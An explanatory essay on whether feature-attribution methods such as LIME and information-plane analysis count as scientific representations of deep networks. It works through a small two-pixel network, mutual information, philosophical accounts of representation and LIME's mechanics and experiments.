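# Feature attribution and information-plane analysis as scientific representations of deep networks

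## Deep networks and two ways of explaining them

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts using examples until the outputs are mostly right. Researchers use such networks to diagnose skin cancer and to search for planets around other stars. Yet Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that even computer scientists often do not understand why the networks succeed or what exactly they learn.

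Feature attribution and information-plane analysis are two responses to this. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Information-plane analysis plots how much each layer of a network retains about the input and about the correct answer over the course of training. Both produce something simpler than the network, such as a highlighted picture or a curve on a chart, which people then use to reason about the network. Philosophers of science have long studied this kind of reasoning with maps, scale models and equations. They ask what justifies applying a conclusion about the simpler thing to the more complicated one, and when it is safe to ignore what the simpler thing leaves out.

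### A network for two-pixel images

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the parts of a network and illustrates them with an example small enough to work through by hand. The example network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, which can represent the brightness of the left and right pixels of a two-pixel image. The numbers pass through four layers of simple units called neurons. The input layer has one neuron per pixel, the two hidden layers have three neurons each, and the output layer has one neuron for each of two labels.

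Each neuron after the input layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by weights, adds up the products and adds a further constant, the bias:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

In the hidden layers, an activation function then changes the result. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero: v = max(0, u). The value v is the neuron's activation. The output neurons skip this step, and the network assigns the label whose output neuron has the largest value.

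In the example, the neurons of the first hidden layer have weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1) on the left and right pixels, and the biases are 0. An image with a dark left pixel and a bright right one, (0, 1), gives the sums 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The third neuron of the next layer has weights −1, 4 and 9 on those activations, so its activation is −1 + 0 + 9 = 8.

To complete the classifier, let its task be to tell whether the left pixel is bright. Let the score for "bright" be the activation of the second neuron in the last hidden layer, and the score for "dark" that of the third neuron plus a bias of 1. The network then labels all four black-and-white images correctly:

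| Image (left, right) | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Score for "dark" | Score for "bright" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | dark |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 9 | 0 | dark |
| (1, 0) | 4, 0, 0 | 8, 12, 0 | 1 | 12 | bright |
| (1, 1) | 5, 0, 0 | 10, 15, 0 | 1 | 15 | bright |

In practice nobody types the weights in. Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known labels. A loss function turns the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels into a single number, which is large when the outputs are badly wrong. Stochastic gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. At each step the computer draws a few examples at random, works out how the loss on them would change if a given weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

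w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 3 and the slope of the loss there is 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.95. The computer updates all the weights at once and repeats this many thousands of times.

Researchers train a network to a low loss on the training examples so that it will also label new images correctly. Its success on images it did not train on is called generalization, and researchers measure it on a test set kept out of training. In a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, a network trains on 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels and is then tested on 10,000 new ones. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images of that size, so the training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

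### Open to inspection and still opaque

Reading a trained network's weights is a poor way to find out what it does, even though, as Kieval (2026) grants in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, one can in principle inspect its complete internal structure by hand. In the two-pixel example, the second neuron of the first hidden layer has weights 0 and −2. Brightness is never negative, so the neuron's sum is never positive and its activation is always 0. The weights from this neuron to the next layer are −7, 6 and 4. The −7 and the 6 are the second and third largest in absolute value of the nine weights between the hidden layers, but neither has any effect on the output for any image.

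No single weight gives a pixel's contribution to the score. Lighting up the right pixel raises the score for "dark" from 1 to 9 when the left pixel is dark, but leaves it at 1 when the left pixel is bright. Kieval contrasts networks with linear statistical models, where changing one variable has a predictable effect on the prediction as long as the others are held fixed. Each term in a linear model has a meaning, even when there are too many terms for anyone to take in.

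The size of deep networks makes them even harder to understand. A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 79,510 weights and biases, and networks that Kieval counts as very small by today's standards have tens of millions. Artificial neurons also tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to a mixture of features with no obvious connection, so examining each neuron to find out what it is for does not help much. Beisbart and Räz likewise say that scientists who know all the parameters still cannot easily map the activity of the neurons to features that people recognize in the data.

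Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, describes the problem with two terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A network lacks algorithmic transparency because nobody can state the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs, and it lacks structural transparency because nobody can tell whether or how the weights implement such rules. People call a network opaque in this sense even when they can see every number in it. Opacity comes in degrees, since anyone can understand the two-pixel network after working through it by hand for a few minutes. Beisbart and Räz make a similar point about small decision trees, which sort inputs by a short series of yes-or-no tests.

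### Why this output, and why does training work?

A request to explain a network can mean two different things. First, someone may want to know why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. If a network correctly labels a photograph "eagle", Duede notes that it may have relied on the blurry background common in wildlife photographs. In that case, the correct label is a poor reason to trust the network with the next photograph.

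In one sense the answer is always available, since one can write out the whole calculation. Beisbart and Räz discuss a similar proposal by Erasmus and colleagues, that a network's outputs have ordinary explanations, such as causal ones, which are just too complex to understand easily. Beisbart and Räz are not persuaded, because computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand the model and its behaviour, and do not seem to have an explanation that only needs interpreting. Whoever is right about the word "explanation", a list of several million multiplications does not help the person who asked about the eagle.

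Feature attribution gives a shorter explanation. The two-pixel network labels the image (1, 1) "bright". With the left pixel off, the label changes to "dark". With the right pixel off, the label stays the same and the score for "bright" drops from 15 to 12. So the left pixel determined the label, and the right one only added to the score. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works in a related way on real networks. It fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. The user of an image classifier gets back the image with some regions marked. In an example in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the marked regions are those with the five largest positive coefficients in the simple model.

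The other request is to explain why training a network on some images yields a network that works on different ones. The training loss alone cannot explain this, because a lookup table that stored all 60,000 training digits with their labels would make no errors on the training set but could not classify a new digit. Good test scores show that trained networks do better than such a table, but not why. Information-bottleneck theory is one attempt at an explanation. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) describe it as a way of analysing networks that is meant to help explain their layered structure, their ability to generalize and how they learn over time. Its central idea is a tradeoff between predicting the label accurately and compressing the input, and the information plane is the chart its proponents use to try to track that tradeoff during training.

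Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Nobody trained the two-pixel network, so there is no training to explain, but one can still ask which pixel mattered. The information plane shows averages over all inputs, so it does not show individual pixels of any particular image.

### Entropy and mutual information

To plot what a layer "retains" about the input, one needs a measure of information. The usual starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

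H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. Suppose that the four images in the table are equally likely. Each has probability ¼, and log₂ ¼ = −2, so H(X) = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. This matches the number of yes-or-no questions that it takes to identify the image: is the left pixel bright, and is the right one? The label Y has two equally likely values, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowledge of one quantity removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

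I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

H(B|A) is the entropy that B still has, on average, once A is known. In the example, the image fixes the label completely, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so the calculation gives the same result in the other direction. A person who knows only the label still has two equally likely images to choose between, which leaves 1 bit of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, and 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

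The third neuron of the first hidden layer is active only for the image (0, 1), so its activation carries about 0.81 bits about the image and about 0.31 bits about the label. The layer as a whole has a different set of activations for each of the four images, so it carries the full 2 bits about the image and the full 1 bit about the label.

Half of the information in these images has no bearing on the task. A summary that recorded only the left pixel would keep the one bit of information about the label and lose one of the two bits about the image. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything relevant and as little else as possible a minimal sufficient statistic. Räz (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance*, connects this notion to Wesley Salmon's older philosophical account of explanation and argues that the information bottleneck can explain something about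 deep networks in Salmon's sense.

Mutual information measures how many bits a summary carries, but does not identify which bits they are. A summary with only the right pixel would also carry 1 bit about the image, but none about the label. Mutual information also depends on how often each input occurs. If the image (1, 1) turned up nine times out of ten, every number above would change even though the weights would be the same.

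### Two senses of "representation"

Computer scientists often call the activations of a layer its "representation" of the input, and call training "representation learning". In this functional sense, as Duede labels it, a representation is a pattern inside the network that affects what the network does next. Philosophers of science mostly use the word in a relational sense, for a model that stands for something else, its target, as a street map stands for a city. Kieval reserves the term "scientific representation" for a representation that licenses surrogative inferences, which are inferences about the target that people draw by reasoning about the model.

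It is easy to confuse the two senses. Duede's example is a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy from its chemical composition. The researchers who built it found that activations in the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that such networks can learn "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that activations can be useful for the prediction, and can even fall into a familiar pattern, without standing for anything in chemistry. The claim that they do stand for something needs its own evidence. From here on, "representation" has the relational sense, and "activations" refers to what a layer computes.

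The relational sense leaves open which thing stands for which. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether a trained network represents some part of the world, such as tumours or alloys. Duede held in 2023 that networks do, as highly idealized models do, while Kieval denies it for general-purpose networks that scientists apply with little regard for theory. Kieval adds that methods for interpreting a network after training mainly explain the network's own activity, and may give little help with the phenomenon that the network makes predictions about. That is a serious limitation for a scientist who wants to learn about alloys, but not for someone whose question is about the network itself. The network is then the target, and the marked image or the information plane is the candidate for representing it.

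## What makes an explanation a scientific representation

A marked image must meet three requirements to count as a scientific representation of a network. It must be about that network (representation), people must be able to draw justified conclusions about the network from it (inference), and whatever it leaves out or distorts must make no difference to those conclusions (neglect). Philosophers of science have mostly discussed these requirements with theories, diagrams and scale models in mind. The map of the London Underground is a simple case in which all three are easy to check.

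The map draws each line in its own colour and marks the stations with ticks and circles. It is not to scale. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only about 260 metres apart, but on the map the gap between them looks much like any other.

### Standing for a target

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes scientific representation as a useful relationship between a source, such as a model or a theory, and its target, and warns that a precise account is very hard to give. Similarity may be part of such an account, but it cannot be all of it. One printed copy of the Underground map is far more like another copy than like a railway, yet it is not a map of the other copy. Similarity also comes in degrees, as Duede notes. A scale model of a bridge may match the bridge in number of parts, then also in proportions, then also in materials, until it is an exact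 replica.

Some philosophers explain representation by shared structure instead. Two things are isomorphic if their parts match one to one and the matching preserves the relations between the parts. Each mark on the railway map matches a station, and neighbouring marks on a line match neighbouring stations. This helps to explain why the map is useful. However, if the map is isomorphic to the railway, then the railway is also isomorphic to the map, but the railway does not represent the map. Isomorphism can also be a coincidence. A wiring diagram that happened to have the same pattern of connections would be isomorphic to the railway even if it had nothing to do with it.

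In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh discuss the philosopher Juan Durán, who requires a formal connection, such as isomorphism or similarity, between a network and the simpler model that explains it. They agree with him, but add that without further constraints such connections are too numerous and easy to find to establish anything.

Denotation is the relation between a name and its bearer. It determines what the map is about, because the people who make and use the map take it to stand for the Underground. But the words "London Underground" also denote the railway, and nobody can plan a journey with those words alone.

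Roman Frigg and James Nguyen start from denotation and add what is missing. They named their account DEKI after its four parts, which work as follows on the map:

1. Denotation. The map as a whole denotes the Underground, and its marks and coloured lines denote particular stations and services.
2. Exemplification. A thing exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. A tailor's swatch exemplifies its colour and weave but not its size. The map, read as a diagram of a railway, exemplifies the order of the stations and the places where lines meet. Its lines also have certain lengths, but it does not exemplify those.
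3. Keying-up. A key turns the exemplified properties into properties that the target might have. On a street map with a scale of 1:10,000, the key turns 5 centimetres into 500 metres. On the Underground map, it turns "next to each other on the dark blue line" into "one stop apart on the Piccadilly line".
4. Imputation. The user ascribes the resulting properties to the target and concludes, for example, that Leicester Square is one stop from Covent Garden.

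The key is easy to overlook when the target is a network. In the two-pixel network, switching off the right pixel of the image (1, 1) lowers the score for "bright" from 15 to 12. Suppose an explanation gives this pixel the number 3. The user imputes something true if the key turns the 3 into "switching this pixel off lowers the score by 3", but something false if the key turns it into "a bright right pixel always adds 3 to the score", since the score is 0 whenever the left pixel is dark. The number and the network are the same in both cases, so users of a highlighted picture without a stated key have to guess which conclusion to draw.

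### Drawing conclusions about the target

The idea that a representation must support surrogative inference goes back to the philosopher Chris Swoyer. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, takes it from Frigg and Nguyen. Surrogative inference means reasoning about a representation to reach a conclusion about the thing it represents. For example, a traveller at Covent Garden can use the London Underground map to work out how to get to Waterloo. On the map, the dark blue line leads one stop to Leicester Square, where it meets the black line, which reaches Waterloo three stops later. She concludes that she can take the Piccadilly line for one stop and then the Northern line for three.

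On Mauricio Suárez's inferential conception, a model represents a target only if its users direct it at that target and it allows competent, informed people to draw specific inferences about the target. The two need not be similar or share a structure. Kieval calls this kind of account deflationary because it explains representation by the practices that justify inferences rather than by a further relation between model and target. Kieval calls accounts that rely on similarity, isomorphism or denotation substantive, and counts DEKI among them.

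The two camps disagree about what makes the traveller's conclusion legitimate. A substantive answer is that the map and the railway have the same pattern of connections. A deflationist can agree that this is why the map works but deny that any one relation explains why all representations work, from maps to equations. Most defenders of substantive accounts also give users a large role, which brings the camps closer in practice. Michael Weisberg bases representation on similarity but has users assign parts of the model to parts of the target. Páez doubts that anyone can achieve similarity or isomorphism between a simple model and an opaque machine-learning model, so he ties representation to what users can do with the simple model.

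Neither answer gives a working test of when an inference is justified, but Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord offer one. On their definition, which Kieval quotes, a model is a scientific representation of a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about that target. A consequence is justified when the scientists who use the model have secured five entitlements. The table applies these entitlements to the map and to an image in which some method has marked the regions responsible for a network's label.

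| Entitlement | Underground map | Marked image |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation: the premise follows from the model | The traveller counts the stops on the right line | The user reads off the marked regions correctly |
| Characterization: the parts of the model have a meaning, in light of what people know about the target | A circle means that passengers can change lines | A mark means that hiding the region would lower the score for the label |
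| Relevance: with that meaning, the model can answer the question | It can give the number of changes but not the length of a walk | It can help with why this photograph got its label but not with how often the network is wrong |
| Measurement: the modellers had good methods for filling in the details | Someone checked which lines serve which stations | The program tried enough altered copies of the photograph |
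| No defeaters: no fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | No engineering works have closed the line | A second run does not mark different regions |

The entitlements depend on one another. Measurement needs some characterization first, because nobody can check which stations are interchanges before deciding whether a five-minute walk along the street counts as changing lines. But having four of the entitlements does not make up for lacking the fifth. The traveller may read the map perfectly and still be stranded on a Sunday when the Northern line is closed. Explanations of networks also face defeaters. Páez notes that with some methods, repeating the sampling can produce a different explanation.

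### Leaving out and distorting

Abstraction leaves out features of the target without putting anything false in their place. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, Newton's theory of gravity represents the changing positions and velocities of the planets but not their changes of colour. The Underground map leaves out ticket prices and the depth of the platforms. Idealization deliberately replaces a feature with something false, as when the map straightens curved tunnels and evens out the distances between stations.

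Either one can be harmless or harmful, depending on the question. Straightening the tunnels doesn't change which line goes where, so the traveller can ignore it when choosing a route. But a tourist who uses the same map to decide whether to walk from Covent Garden to Leicester Square may pay for a 260-metre train ride.

A model can distort almost everything and still be useful. Duede describes the lattice gas automaton, which physicists have used to model flowing liquids and gases on a flat grid in discrete time steps. It can reproduce large-scale flow patterns with much less computation than a full simulation. But anyone who took the grid's points and edges for parts of a real fluid would infer physical dependencies that the fluid does not have.

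In *SIDEs* (2024), Emily Sullivan asks when a departure from the truth in explanations of machine learning is a successful idealization and when it is a deceptive distortion. She builds on the minimalist view, which holds that a good idealization distorts only things that make no difference to what the scientist wants to explain. Michael Strevens gives the example of the textbook explanation of Boyle's law, which treats gas molecules as if they never collided. Real molecules collide all the time, but the collisions do not affect the relation between pressure and volume. Sullivan also considers the norms and practices around a model's limitations and appropriate use. For example, the Underground map would mislead passengers if they took it for a street map, but they widely know that it is not to scale.

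The two-pixel network is small enough to test directly for harmless neglect. The second neuron of the first hidden layer is never active, so an explanation that leaves it out loses nothing. The third neuron is active for only one of the four black-and-white images, (0, 1), but without it the network scores that image 3 for "bright" and 1 for "dark" and mislabels it. An explanation of how the network handles all four images therefore has to include this neuron, although an explanation of why (1, 1) is "bright" can safely leave it out.

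Knoks and Raleigh see no reason in principle why a simplified model of a deep network could not provide some genuine understanding, but they think it is unusually hard to tell whether the simplifications are harmless. Economists who build a simplified model of an economy choose what to leave out and have some idea of how much it matters. People want an explanation of a network because they do not know how it turns inputs into outputs, so they have little basis for judging what the explanation leaves out or when the omissions might matter. This is one reason philosophers still disagree about whether LIME gives acceptable idealizations.

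Their worry is serious, but researchers can study a network in ways that economists cannot study an economy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network's internal workings exactly and intervene on any part of it at any time. They can therefore delete a neuron that an explanation ignores and see whether the outputs change, but they cannot repeat this for every possible input. Someone who tested the third neuron only on images with a bright left pixel would wrongly conclude that it never matters.

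### A complete account that explains badly

An explanation can be better for leaving things out. A full trace of a network's computation on one input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation", amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. They conclude that such traces are typically not good explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

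In the two-pixel network, the trace for the image (1, 1) contains 21 multiplications. It runs from the first sum, 4 + 1 = 5, to the final comparison of 15 for "bright" with 1 for "dark".

This calculation is complete and accurate, but the person asking for an explanation already knew what it proves, that the network labels the image "bright". She probably wanted to know which pixel mattered, and the calculation does not answer this directly. She could trace the 15 backwards and find that it equals 3 × (4 + 1), with the 4 coming from the left pixel and the 1 from the right. But switching off the left pixel lowers the score to 0, rather than to 3 as this breakdown suggests, because the third neuron of the first hidden layer, which is inactive in this calculation, becomes active and suppresses the score. To find this out, she has to run the network again on a different image.

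The problem gets worse as networks grow. Even for the digit classifier with one hidden layer, the trace for a single image contains 79,400 multiplications. Kieval uses the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term "unfathomable" for large networks, meaning that nobody could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The trace meets the requirement on neglect as well as anything could, at least for its one input. But it does badly on inference, because the people who need the explanation cannot draw the conclusions they want from it.

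Making an account shorter is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original data. They look for compressions that people can understand and use, preferably in terms of features the network learned. The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system may require a very precise account, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model.

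### Wrong about the network, but still about it

A model that gets its target wrong can still represent it. A 1990 map of the London Underground includes Aldwych station, which closed in 1994, so the map is wrong about today's network. It can be wrong about London because it is a map of London. A map of the Paris Métro leaves out every London station, but that doesn't make it wrong about London. Duede says that misrepresenting something is a way of representing it, just badly, and that most scientific models misrepresent their targets.

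DEKI easily allows for misrepresentation, because denotation settles what the map is about and the user may then impute something false to that target. Misrepresentation is harder to explain on a theory that says representing a target is simply being similar or isomorphic to it. A bad enough map of London would then not be a map of London, and so could not misrepresent it.

Explanations of networks can fail in the same way. For example, the rule "the two-pixel network outputs 'bright' if the left pixel is more than half bright" correctly predicts the network's output for all four black-and-white images. But if both pixels are at a tenth of full brightness, the network's scores are 1.5 for "bright" and 1 for "dark", so it outputs "bright" where the rule predicts "dark". The rule still represents the network, but misrepresents it for dim images like this one.

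An explanation may also match all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. On black-and-white images the rule is behaviourally faithful, but it has no steps that correspond to the hidden layers, so it would be a mistake to infer from it that the network compares the left pixel with a threshold of one half. That mistake does not matter to someone who only wants to predict the labels of black-and-white images.

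Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar idea to the activations inside a network. They adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when a pattern of activations stands for a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting. To test the last criterion, researchers copy the relevant activations from an input that has the property into the network's processing of one that lacks it. If the activations stand for fur, copying them from a picture of a cat should make the network more likely to treat a car as furry. Passing the test is evidence of more than a correlation between the activations and fur, but it concerns what parts of a network stand for, not whether someone's explanation of the network is good.

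### Whether networks represent the world

Sceptics have argued that networks cannot be scientific representations because their internal structure is so hard to interpret that nobody can reason from its parts to parts of the world. Sullivan replied in 2023 that this assumes too rigid an idea of representation. According to Kieval's summary, Sullivan compares networks to highly idealized toy models, which may be very unlike their targets and still represent them, because scientists interpret them in the right way. Duede also argues that a network can represent something even if nobody can say what its hidden layers stand for. He thinks it is enough that the numbers in its input and output layers stand for things such as an athlete's height and points per game.

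Kieval agrees that people who build networks make idealizing assumptions. But he thinks scientists divide a toy model into parts, let the parts stand for features of the target, and reason about those parts, whereas with a generic network they feed in the data and read off a prediction. He grants that choices about data processing and architecture can secure relevance, one of the five entitlements, and that choices about sampling and input variables can secure another, measurement. Reading off a prediction is a special case of derivation. Characterization is missing because there are no agreed norms for interpreting the weights and neurons. If every entitlement is necessary, a generic network does not qualify as a scientific representation.

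A defender of Suárez could reply that any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another counts as surrogative inference, in which case networks would qualify as representations. Kieval considers this reply and worries that it makes representation almost trivial. He is also dissatisfied with the strict alternative, because it excludes a large class of successful scientific tools.

His own proposal is that a network's design can provide part of the characterization. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structure, has a constraint that its estimated distances between amino acids should obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Scientists who build such knowledge into a network have some reason to expect it to learn real structure, even though they cannot tell what each part stands for.

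Kieval accepts that a network's predictions have content that scientists can use, and Duede accepts that there is no good reason to assign meanings to individual neurons and weights. They disagree partly about how much a representation requires, and in particular whether a network can be one if its internal parts have no interpretation. If "representation" is meant to cover only models that people can reason with, Kieval has the better case about generic networks, since a long enough table of predictions would serve the scientist just as well. His case is weaker for networks like AlphaFold2, which are still being debated. TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications* lists a May 2026 talk in which Schuster and Galli offered a DEKI analysis of AlphaFold2.

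Whether an explanation represents a network is a different question. Knoks and Raleigh warn that papers often discuss both questions together, and that "model" sometimes means the network and sometimes the simplified model of it. Páez calls the simplified models "models of models". In Boge's terms (*Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*), the target of such explanations is a class of models, not a phenomenon in the world.

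Kieval's objection to generic networks does not apply to these explanations. Nobody assigned meanings to the network's weights, but the people who design an attribution method or an information plane say, at least roughly, what its scores or axes stand for. They may still be wrong about what they measured, or too vague for a particular question, so one has to check each method separately.

An explanation can also represent a network correctly even when the network relies on the wrong things. If a network labeled an image "eagle" because of the blurry background, an explanation that marks the background correctly represents the network. Drawing a conclusion about birds requires separate evidence that connects the network to the world. Sullivan stressed this in earlier work. According to Knoks and Raleigh, she thought that a network for detecting melanoma could improve people's understanding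 of how to classify moles, but she did not think that a network trained to guess sexual orientation from people's appearance could explain how the two are related.

Boge describes one way to take the further step, in which scientists use an explanation to find out which variables a successful network relies on, and then use those variables to build a separate model that they do understand. He cites physicists who turned the information in a trained network into a readable formula. But they used well-understood benchmark data, and Boge cautions that doing this might be significantly harder with data that nobody understands yet.

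## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME is one of the best-known ways to produce marked images like those in the previous section. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to help people decide whether to act on a prediction, or whether to use a model at all. LIME is local, meaning that it explains one prediction at a time. It is also model-agnostic, because it only has to run the model and record the outputs, so it works on deep networks and any other classifier.

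LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs. This model is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the network near the input being explained. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's.

### From a photograph to a few marked patches

Suppose a network labels a photograph "lion". LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In the experiments in Damien Garreau and Dina Mardaoui's *What does LIME really see in images?*, photographs had about 60 superpixels on average. If the input is text, LIME divides it into words. A row of ones and zeros records which parts are present, so an intact photograph with 60 superpixels is represented by a row of 60 ones.

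The choice of parts limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

Next, the standard image version of LIME makes altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every superpixel independently has a 50% chance of being filled with its own average colour and is otherwise left alone. LIME runs the network on each copy to get the probability of "lion". It also gives each copy a proximity weight, which is higher the more of the original is left.

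Finally, LIME fits a linear model, which predicts the probability by adding up one coefficient for each patch present. LIME chooses the coefficients that bring these sums as close as possible to the network's outputs, and copies with a high proximity weight count for more. The marked patches are those with the largest positive coefficients. A patch with a negative coefficient counts against the label.

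LIME's explanation is only loosely local. In a typical copy of a photograph with 60 superpixels, about 30 are painted over, yet with the default settings the copy still has a proximity weight of 0.50, compared with 1 for the original. A copy with only one superpixel painted over would have a weight above 0.99, but choosing superpixels by coin toss almost never produces one. The coefficients therefore mostly describe how the network responds to badly damaged versions of the photograph.

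Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of the test posts right, but for one post, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a pattern in this dataset that would not help it on others.

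### The objective and its symbols

*Why Should I Trust You?* states the whole procedure as one minimization problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the network, reduced to a single output such as the probability of "lion". G is a family of simple models, for example all linear models, and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the lowest sum of L and Ω.

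For L, the paper uses a weighted squared loss, which adds up the squared errors over all the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each copy appears in two forms. The altered photograph z is the input to the network, while the row of ones and zeros z′ is the input to the linear model, g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …. The standard image version adds a constant to this sum. The proximity weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel:

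πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance, and σ is the kernel width. The original has distance 0 and therefore weight 1, and a copy at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37. A small σ gives nearly all the weight to the copies closest to the original, while a very large σ weights all the copies almost equally.

The paper sets Ω to infinity if g has more than K nonzero coefficients, which forbids explanations with more than K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the remaining coefficients by ordinary least squares. The standard image version skips this selection and uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients but doesn't remove any parts.

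### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether explanations change what people believe about a model. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and used them to train a simple classifier on features from Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

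The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

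| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can help people notice a fault of this kind, but the test was easy. Snow fills whole patches of a photograph, so superpixels capture it well. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, and a second look alone might have helped. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the study cannot show whether LIME would have led them to distrust a good one.

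The same paper tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review. Because these classifiers were simple enough to read, the researchers knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. But even when an explanation identifies the right parts of an input, the scores it gives them can be hard to interpret.

### Two features and four copies

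A function of two on/off features shows how the scores arise, because its input has only four possible copies: (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0). In this example, the input to explain is (1,1). The function AND outputs 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise.

If all four copies have equal weight, a feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. For AND, the outputs with the first feature on are 1 and 0, which average ½, and the outputs with it off are both 0. Its coefficient is therefore ½, and by symmetry so is the second feature's.

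If the weight halves with each feature that is off, the four copies have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼. An exponential kernel gives exactly these weights if D is the straight-line distance between rows of ones and zeros and σ is about 1.2. The coefficient is still a difference of averages, now weighted. For AND, the average with the first feature on is (1 × 1 + ½ × 0) / (1 + ½) = ⅔ and the average with it off is 0, so each feature gets ⅔.

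For exclusive-or with equal weights, the average output is ½ whether either feature is on or off, so both coefficients are 0. With the halving weights, the average is ⅓ when the feature is on and ⅔ when it is off, so both coefficients are −⅓. The table also includes the two-pixel network from earlier, with its score for "bright" as the output.

| Function, explained at (1,1) | Coefficients with equal weights | Coefficients with weights 1, ½, ½, ¼ |
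|---|---|---|
| AND | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅔ |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 0 | −⅓, −⅓ |
| Two-pixel network (left, right) | 13.5, 1.5 | 14, 2 |

Both features matter in exclusive-or, even though both get zeros. The output at (1,1) is 0, and switching off either feature changes it to 1. But each feature raises the output when the other is off and lowers it when the other is on, and with equal weights these effects cancel out. The poor fit is one warning sign. With equal weights, the best linear model predicts ½ for all four copies and accounts for none of the variation in the output. Even with the halving weights, it accounts for only a fifth. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest estimating the fidelity on the copies and showing it to the user.

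The two weightings measure different effects, so neither is the correct one. As the kernel gets narrower, the coefficients for exclusive-or approach −1, which is the effect of turning on one feature while the other is on. Equal weights give the average effect over both settings of the other feature. Users therefore need to know the weighting to interpret a LIME score, and both kinds are in use. *ExpProof* (2025), which certifies explanations of confidential models, lets the user choose between an exponential kernel and equal weights.

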